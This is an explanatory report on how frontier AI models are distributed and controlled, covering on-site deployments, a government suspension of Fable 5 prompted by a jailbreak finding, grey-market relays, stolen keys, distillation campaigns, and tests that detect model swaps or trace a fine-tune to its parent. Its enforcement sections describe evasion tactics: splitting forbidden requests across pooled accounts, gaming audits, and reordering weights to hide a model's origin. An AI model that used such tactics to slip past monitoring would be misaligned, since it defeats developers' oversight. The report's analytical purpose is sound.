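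The documents do not make fully clear what data Anthropic receives. Google tells customers they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic tells them that retained data stays in Google's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs where Google stores them. Google also offers Claude in two forms, one that it manages and one that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic processes the data itself only in the second. A hospital would need to know which form it was buying before it could tell patients who might read their records.

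### Claude inside a customer's data centre

In December 2026 AWS and Anthropic began offering Claude inside customers' own buildings. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), the customer supplies the space and electricity, while AWS installs and operates the machines. Staff use Claude through the same interface as on Bedrock, but the model runs on site. The oil company Petrobras and the bank Akbank are among the organisations considering it.

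Since the processors are in the building, a working copy of the weights must be there too. AWS operates the machines that hold it, and Amazon says that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic. The customer has physical access to the machines but isn't meant to control them. Amazon's account of the security design is mainly about protecting customers' prompts from outsiders. It does not explain what would stop a customer from extracting the weights, whether AWS could erase them remotely, or how long the machines could keep running without a connection to AWS.

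Prompts and answers remain on site during inference. According to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026), neither AWS nor Anthropic will have access to prompts, outputs or uploaded files. AWS presumably still receives information about the machines' condition and how heavily customers use them, because it has to maintain and bill for them.

That may be too absolute. Amazon bases the privacy promise on "Zero Operator Access", a design meant to keep the operator's staff from reading customers' data. AWS uses the same design on ordinary Bedrock, but with an exception for abuse detection that lets it store and review Fable traffic. Amazon's description of the on-site service doesn't establish whether the exception applies there. If it does, AWS may still read flagged conversations; otherwise, the customer may be the only party able to notice a pattern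 of misuse.

The answer affects which models AWS can install. Amazon names Claude Opus, and Opus 4.8 is exempt from the 30-day retention rule, but Fable isn't. To run Fable on site under current rules, a customer would need an exemption from Anthropic, stored logs that AWS could review, or the system that sends alerts to the customer's own staff.

A customer can also share its installation with what Amazon calls "trusted communities", such as the agencies in a national AI programme or the research partners of a regulated company. A ministry might buy the service and admit 40 agencies of its choosing, each with its own staff and contractors. Claude's trained refusals would still apply to them, but if no records left the site, Anthropic would have to rely on the ministry to find out who had misused the model and for what.

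### Claude inside a targeting system

An integrator can separate a developer from the use of its model even more completely. Maven is an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, a US data-analysis company. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

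Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Claude might have summarised the outdated intelligence or done nothing relevant. Without records from the system, a developer can't tell which, so it can't judge whether the customer respected the developer's limits on use.

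Human approval is just as hard to verify from outside. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but several teams may have worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how carefully anyone checked a target. To know whether the approval was more than a formality, a developer would need to learn what each officer saw and how long the officer spent on it. Monitoring only prompts and answers would not show either.

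### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5 launched, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control directive arrived on 12 June and ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

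The shut-off spread quickly. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves an Anthropic status notice timestamped 00:50 on 13 June, apparently in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), about three and a half hours after the directive arrived. Thirty-six minutes later, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). These are the times of the announcements, and access may have ended slightly earlier or later.

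It also reached companies further down the chain. Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that gives its customers access to several developers' models. At 08:25 UTC it warned them that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft's service also lost the models, since Anthropic later promised to restore access on both. Anthropic's statements give no times for either.

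In this episode, Anthropic and its distributors could block everyone from using the model within hours because a few companies controlled the machines. They could not block only foreign nationals, because none of them had checked every user's nationality. An American engineer at an American company lost access along with everyone the government wanted to exclude.

Amazon had supplied the finding behind the directive. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same tasks. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, hosts Claude and sells competing models, so its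 motives were open to question even if its finding was accurate.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to either fix the weakness or take the models offline. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that if this were enough to recall a widely used model, the same standard would halt almost all new releases.

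Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the model's return to Bedrock the same day. One of Bedrock's two interfaces still returned an error in every region Classmethod checked on 1 July, but it worked when Classmethod tried again on 5 July.

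Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless coding requests more often. The companies running the model could install the classifier, so customers did not have to. If customers had held the weights on machines they controlled, each would have had to install it, and anyone who wanted to use the technique could have left it out.

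## How does the grey market in model access work?

OpenAI's approval rule of November 2026 applies to intermediaries that want to deal with OpenAI openly. Relays, which don't ask for approval, hold a stock of accounts, forward customers' requests through them and pass back the answers. Most of what researchers know about this trade concerns China, where people call relays "transfer stations" and where the main US developers do not allow their models to be used.

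To a customer, a relay looks much like a legitimate aggregator. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains that customers point their software at the relay's server instead of Anthropic's and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They don't need a foreign credit card or a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise their location.

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers advertising openly on shopping, messaging and code-sharing sites. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Chinese rules forbid AI services that have not registered and passed a security assessment, but most relays escape punishment, according to Qian, and the risk grows with the size of the business.

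### From the account supplier to the buyer

At the top of the chain, suppliers register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Other merchants sell them the foreign phone numbers and virtual payment cards they need to pass sign-up checks. Account pools then combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and switch to another whenever a developer flags one.

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, draws on relays' price lists and a Chinese forum where relay operators discuss their work. Lenhard describes the relay as the customer-facing part of a pool. It bills customers, answers support questions and competes on price. Secondary sellers buy access wholesale from relays and repackage it for individuals.

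Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain, although Lenhard notes that many operators run both a pool and a relay. This division of labour makes the trade hard to disrupt. If a developer closes all of one relay's accounts, whoever supplied them can supply accounts to the relay that replaces it.

Some of the access sold on the grey market comes from authorized channels. Pools hold accounts with the developers and logins for consumer products built on the models, and Lenhard reports that any customer-support chatbot without strict limits is also a target. If the hospital's integrator had given the model loose instructions, strangers could have used it to answer programming questions at the integrator's expense, and AWS would have seen only that the integrator's usage had risen. This is diversion, in which a genuine product passes from an authorized channel to an unauthorized buyer,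 and it can happen without the integrator's knowledge.

The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model or a lower price. Larger organisations buy too. A congressional committee named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities as customers of services that operators built from public relay code, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

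Hackers use the same methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a China-linked group targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia had adopted relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another China-linked group tried to use a program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

### How a relay can charge two cents on the dollar

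Developers charge for API use by the token, a fragment of a word. Lenhard found a package listed on a price-comparison site for 425 yuan (about $60, at roughly seven yuan to the dollar). It bought usage that would have cost $3,333 at Anthropic's list prices, which works out to about 2 cents per dollar of usage. (Lenhard's page gives 13 cents, which comes from dividing yuan by dollars without converting.) Among the 49 relays Lenhard tracks, the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%.

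Qian puts the usual price higher, at one yuan (about 14 cents) per dollar of usage. Both figures are advertised prices, so they don't show which model the buyer received or how many tokens the relay charged for. Lenhard's company also sells fraud detection, which gives it an interest in making the market look large and alarming.

Part of the discount comes from accounts that cost the relay little. Operators collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, buy other people's unused quota, and exploit educational and corporate discounts. They also split subscriptions among customers. A flat monthly plan can cost far less than the same usage through the API, because the developer expects most subscribers to use only part of their allowance. Suppose a $200 plan allowed usage worth $4,000 at list prices. A relay that shared the plan among 20 customers and used the whole allowance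 would pay 5 cents per dollar of usage.

Fraud can bring the cost close to zero. Some suppliers open accounts with stolen credit cards, while others pay with their own and reverse the charge after using the service. Qian could not establish how much of the market's supply comes from fraud and how much from the milder tricks.

Relays also profit by cheating their customers. A buyer who selects Anthropic's best model may get a cheaper one under the same label, and researchers who audited 17 relays found these swaps were widespread. A relay can also inflate the number of tokens it charges for. Developers normally discount text a customer sends repeatedly, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. When a relay moves the customer from one account to another, the customer loses the discount and pays the full rate for the same text again. Qian notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether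 a relay does this deliberately.

A third possible source of income is selling customers' logs. The relay can read every prompt and answer that passes through it, including a programmer's code, the model's attempts to fix it and the version that finally worked, all of which is useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays use low prices to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate online, but Qian could not verify whether relays sell logs systematically, or to whom. An anonymous operator on Lenhard's forum claimed that distillers had made millions, but this is weak evidence.

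Because of model swaps, a criminal who pays for a frontier model may get a much weaker one. According to Qian, the substitute may be one of Anthropic's smaller models, whose safeguards still apply, or in the worst case another company's model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, to which Anthropic's conditions do not apply.

### How many relays are there?

The largest count comes from the security firm Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the firm's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of internet scanning data. The count later grew to more than 80,000. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could remove most of them.

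The figure counts servers, and one business may run many of them. It may also include relays that people set up for themselves, as some Chinese developers do to keep their prompts private. But the scan may have missed much of the market. Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two related programs, while almost every relay Lenhard examined ran one of two entirely different programs. The rise to 80,000 could reflect better scanning as well as real growth.

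Team Cymru also measured traffic over eight days in late August. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to a cluster of 304 relays in the United States, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

The researchers could not read the prompts or the answers. They thought the volume sent to Anthropic was consistent with large-scale automated querying, but could not say whether that was distillation or some other abuse. The ratio would also fit ordinary programming, because a coding assistant may send thousands of lines of a customer's files to get back a ten-line change.

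Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that most of the traffic in a smaller sample of 100 servers came from China and went to Western AI services. Some groups of servers seemed to be used to get around regional bans, and others for distillation. Cimpanu adds that criminals use relays to hide their use of hacked accounts and to power illegal services, such as apps that make fake nude images.

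Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rose above normal in the days after US developers released new models. Customers may have been rushing to try the models, but Chainalysis says it cannot confirm the cause from its data.

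### Stolen keys and hijacked cloud accounts

Some grey-market access is stolen. A company's software identifies itself to an API with a secret key, and anyone who steals the key can run up charges on the company's account. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some attackers wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to users banned by a provider or people in sanctioned countries.

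Victims can lose a great deal of money before they notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on cases handled by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) cites the extremes from the same research, which were $100,000 in one day and nearly $1 million before the victim noticed.

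Gateways, the programs companies use to manage their access to several models, are attractive targets because they hold many keys. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on gateways and found that the attacks exposed both the keys issued by model providers and the keys the gateways issued to their own users. A thief could therefore steal access in bulk from an intermediary even if a developer had approved it for handling its customers carefully.

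Researchers measure the search for unprotected systems by setting up decoys. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose organisers resold the access they found. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 14 decoy servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Most requests only checked what was available, for example by requesting a list of models, so the total is a better measure of how many people are looking than of how much they steal.

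In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's cloud, and had sold others the means to make harmful images with it. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants and said they were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Collecting damages from people spread across these places would be much harder than seizing the website, which took one court order.

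Know-your-customer checks also don't stop the use of stolen access, because the account belongs to a real company that passed the check honestly. The developer's best clue is a change in how the account is used, such as an accounting firm's account suddenly generating images all night.

### Distillation through proxy accounts

Training one model on another's answers is a common and often legitimate technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and others offer customers tools for it. Developers object when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic also argues that the resulting model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the competitor then releases the weights, no distribution channel can impose conditions on their use.

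Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produced data for training a reasoning model.

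The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. One relay network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. The networks also spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds.

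Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded.

The White House made a similar accusation in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that groups based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale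 Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and alleges that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

The advisory lists relays, direct APIs, cloud providers and aggregators as access routes. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. Some aggregators remove information about the user from each request, which protects distillers as much as it protects the privacy of honest customers. A developer that had shut down every relay would therefore still have to watch its authorized channels.

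According to the agencies, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about ten weeks when the advisory appeared, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule had applied from the start. Retention may have helped investigators discover the extraction, but evidently didn't prevent it.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It states that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. This error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists of which company copied which model, though it doesn't refute the wider accusation, which several US companies support from their own records.

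Chinese officials reject the accusations. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reported that the embassy called the claims "pure slander". In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that US developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies who say the developers trained on their work illegally. Those lawsuits are relevant to how much sympathy the developers deserve, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

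### What a relay does to enforcement

The developer or its cloud provider still runs the model, unless the relay has substituted another company's, so Qian's statement that the relay's operator controls inference for its customers is not strictly accurate. The relay prevents the developer from knowing who is using the model, which weakens some controls far more than others.

| Control | Effect of a relay |
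|---|---|
| Trained refusals and filters | Still apply to each request, unless the relay substitutes another company's model |
| Account monitoring | One account mixes many people's requests, and one person's requests may be scattered over many accounts |
| Limits on region and ownership | The developer sees the relay's location and the details of whoever registered the account |
| Logs | The text remains wherever the operator keeps it, but may not lead to a person |
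| Bans | Remove an account from the pool and leave the user free to continue |

If an attacker sent 300 versions of a forbidden request through 300 different accounts, each account might show only one blocked request among a day's ordinary programming. The model's developer could still catch the attacker by comparing text across accounts if the versions were similar. This would be much harder if the attacker instead split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, because the questions would have little in common.

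Banning an account in the pool mostly punishes the wrong people. A student and a ransomware author may share the account, and both would be moved to another one on their next request. The developer would not learn who either of them is. Identifiers for individual users, such as OpenAI's SafetyID, would not help, because a relay's operator has no reason to send truthful ones.

Some accounts also have more permissions than others. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. Security research is the most worrying, because a developer may loosen its cyber filters for people it believes to be defenders. If a relay added such an account to its pool, all its customers might get the looser filters too.

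### What the countermeasures have achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. The check applies only to certain uses and to accounts that Anthropic's systems flag. Qian reports that fraudsters can generate convincing documents and faces with AI, or send agents to poorer countries to recruit real people to complete the check. In an earlier trade of this kind, merchants in Cambodia and Kenya sold iris scans for under $30. The recruits may later find that someone has opened a bank account in their name. Qian wrote part of the article in mainland China and reports reaching Claude through a VPN connection in Singapore without triggering the check.

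Two months after the new checks, Lenhard still found relay discounts of more than 90%, so the checks did not end cheap access. If they had made accounts scarce, relay prices should have risen, but nobody has published a consistent series of prices from before and after. The checks may therefore have removed some suppliers without the effect showing.

Bans are only a small setback for suppliers. A supplier can replace a banned account within hours, according to Qian. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes middlemen who take cryptocurrency without asking for identification and then fund an account with the developer. If the developer bans the account, it can trace it only as far as the middleman. Frequent bans make relays less reliable, though, and a company that needs a dependable service may decide that the discount isn't worth the interruptions.

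Detection has worked better against large campaigns than against individuals, because a distiller needs many similar requests. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. But the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax had already gone through, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it prevented.

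Because relays spread their traffic over several developers and clouds, companies need to share evidence to counter them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Team Cymru gave the addresses of the relays it found to the affected providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that developers analyse the networks behind relays, and says that such data has helped it disrupt abuse. Blocking an address can affect a whole relay and every account behind it, so it is more useful than banning one account. But operators can rent new servers or send traffic through home internet connections, and none of these companies has published figures on how long a blocked relay stays offline.

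The September advisory recommends all of this and, more aggressively, that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. The Next Web objected that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Relays make such mistakes more likely, because a student's questions may arrive through the same account as a distiller's. The student would probably blame the relay, since customers already suspect relays of substituting cheaper models.

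## How can a model or a fine-tune be traced to its source?

A relay's customer who suspects that the relay has swapped models wants to know which one is answering, and a developer that finds an unfamiliar model on a download site wants to know whether it was made from one of the developer's own. The answers matter because a model's safety conditions don't carry over to a substitute and are hard to enforce against a modified copy that nobody can recognise. The customer usually has only the text of the answers to go on, whereas the developer can often download the unfamiliar model and examine its weights.

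### Which model is answering?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial APIs that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They began with code published with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used an unofficial one. They found the rest by searching other public code for the same web addresses. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers, although individuals who disclose no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services.

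The researchers closely tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints, meaning addresses at which a service offers a particular model. The worst result was on questions based on the US medical licensing exam, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API but only about 37.00% through the unofficial services. On a legal test, its score fell by 40 to 43 percentage points.

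The medical result shows that customers got much worse answers than they paid for, but not that the services had substituted a cheaper model. The audit's own identity test found the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash behind all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators had reduced how much the model reasons before it answers, which would save money without changing the model.

The identity test, LLMmap, sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the known model whose list is closest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest model was not the advertised one. For example, one service's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official API did.

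Some of the 11 mismatches are hard to believe. Two pointed to a more expensive model than the one advertised, which a cheating seller has no reason to supply. Two services' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the official results on a difficult mathematics competition. When Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. But in tests reported in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight of the audit's 24 endpoints would have failed even if every service had been honest. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival test, but the gap between the two false-positive rates is large enough to make 45.83% a poor estimate of how often relays swap models. The case against the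 supposed GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because a second test and the model's falling scores also suggested a swap.

The audit also compared how the models responded to jailbreaks. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the unofficial services. A researcher who tested the model through one of these services would have overestimated its safety.

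### Comparing samples from two endpoints

Asking a model its name can't reliably identify it, because the operator can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity. Statistical tests instead compare many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined one such test, Model Equality Testing, which Zhang and colleagues used as their second test.

The auditor sends the same prompts to the official endpoint and the suspect one, and collects several answers from each. A program measures the similarity of any two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. If both endpoints run the same model, an official answer should resemble a suspect answer about as much as it resembles another official one. The test statistic is the average similarity among official answers, plus the average among suspect answers, minus twice the average between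 the two groups. If the averages were 12, 12 and 11, the statistic would be 2. The program then shuffles the answers between the groups perhaps 1,000 times, recalculating the statistic each time. If three shuffles produced a value of 2 or more, the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, would be about 0.003.

This test works much less well when a relay swaps only some of its answers. Cai and colleagues mixed a model's answers with those of a compressed copy, whose weights were stored with fewer digits. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test caught the swap about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues found that it missed 18.67% of even complete swaps.

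Honest hosts also produce different text from one another because they choose different randomness settings, add their own instructions and use different software. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that once an auditor raises the alarm threshold enough to tolerate these differences, Model Equality Testing and a similar test, given 200 requests, detect none of the endpoints that swap 10% of answers.

API-TAIL runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest host's unusual settings shift all the scores together, so the program first adjusts for any common shift, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers coming from a substitute model, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments.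 It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and in one such experiment it never caught the swap.

The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model to run it locally. A customer can therefore use API-TAIL to check a host of Qwen but not a relay that claims to sell Claude. Anthropic could check the relay if it bought access like any other customer.

Fang and colleagues designed a test that needs only text. Its questions cover obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong, but other models often give a different one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its stored ones on 1.3% of questions, while those from one relay's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 43.8%. In controlled trials, the test detected all 155 swaps that would have made commercial sense and flagged none of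 the 16 genuine endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

The same test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six real relay platforms. Six of the seven claimed to offer Claude models, and two were close to the threshold. Several platforms sold the same Claude model at two prices, and the cheaper version usually deviated more from the original. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and quality, but they compared only 24 endpoints across different services and models.

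A relay that recognises an audit's questions can send them to the genuine model and send other users' questions to a cheaper one. Fixed question sets, such as LLMmap's, are easy to recognise. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each model, which makes the audit harder, but not impossible, to recognise.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an API may report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter, "x", and checked whether the average values had changed. They detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and monitoring GPT-4.1 hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents.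 But the method doesn't show whether the change was in the model, the software or the processors. It also works only where an API returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did. Cai and colleagues reported that in March 2025 neither Anthropic nor Bedrock returned them.

Secure hardware could give stronger proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3%. The customer must trust the chip maker instead of the host, and the host must agree to provide the statements. A relay has no reason to agree, but a developer could make providing them a condition of authorization.

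### Checks that developers run on other companies' hosts

A developer of open-weight models can't choose who hosts them, but it can publish how well each host runs them. Moonshot AI began doing this for its Kimi K2 models after customers complained about tool calls, the structured requests a model generates to have other software do something, such as search a database.

EvalScope's *k2 verifier* describes a program that sends a host a standard set of prompts and checks whether the host calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's official API. The F1 score combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. If the official API called a tool on 1,000 prompts, the host on 900, and both on 800, the score would be about 84%.

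Moonshot's own API averaged only 76% in repeated tests of Kimi K2 Thinking because the model's answers vary, so the company set the pass mark at 73%. Two hosts fell below this mark in the November 2025 results listed in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, with 72.22% and 68.10%. A second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. It was 100% on Moonshot's API, 85.76% on Google's Vertex service and 84.63% at Together, another host.

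A host can get low scores without having swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and at first got results very different from those of Moonshot AI, the model's developer. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says incorrect settings caused many of the anomalies that customers reported.

That document introduces a broader set of six checks, which cover settings, image reading, long mathematics problems, tool calls and programming. They take about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access so that they can fix problems before a release. None of the checks measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so a host that had removed the refusals without damaging the model's other abilities could probably pass.

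### What the fine-tuner declares

The easiest way to learn a fine-tune's origin is to read what its maker wrote. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an uploader can name the parent model in a "base model" field, and some licences require fine-tuners to name the parent. Anyone can read the field without running a test, but the uploader can leave it blank or name the wrong model.

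A digital signature makes part of the record harder to forge. The developer's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one number in the weights, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer released exactly this file. Fine-tuning, merging and compression produce a new file, so the old signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new file must sign it and declare the hash of its parent.

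A bill of materials extends the record to a whole product by listing the base model, training data and software that went into it, ideally with a hash for each. If the hospital's integrator kept one, and the base model's developer found a dangerous flaw, the integrator could check at once whether the drug chatbot was affected.

These records have no false-alarm rate in the statistical sense, because they contain only what people declare. They work well among firms that want to cooperate. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a start-up that downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch. A signature would prove that the start-up released the file, but not that it trained the model from scratch.

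### Comparing weights

A new model starts training with random weights. A fine-tune starts with its parent's weights instead, and this shared starting point leaves traces. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models started from separate sets of random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so in two separately trained models there is no reason for unit 1 to do the same job. In a fine-tune, unit 1 normally still resembles unit 1 of the parent. The test has four steps:

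1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each row in one is to each row in the other.
2. Pair the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's.
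4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of so high a correlation between independent models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

When five units all pair with their counterparts, every d is zero and r is 1. If the first two swap matches, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. Random pairings give an average r of zero.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the same design, which form 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs they report, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The test linked Llemma, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, to its parent even after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself.

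This test requires the weights of both models, and it fails if someone reorders the units in one of them, which can be done without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that uses two parts of each layer whose units must be in the same order for the model to work. It pairs the units of the two models once using each part and checks whether the two pairings agree, so reordering both parts together doesn't hide the relationship.

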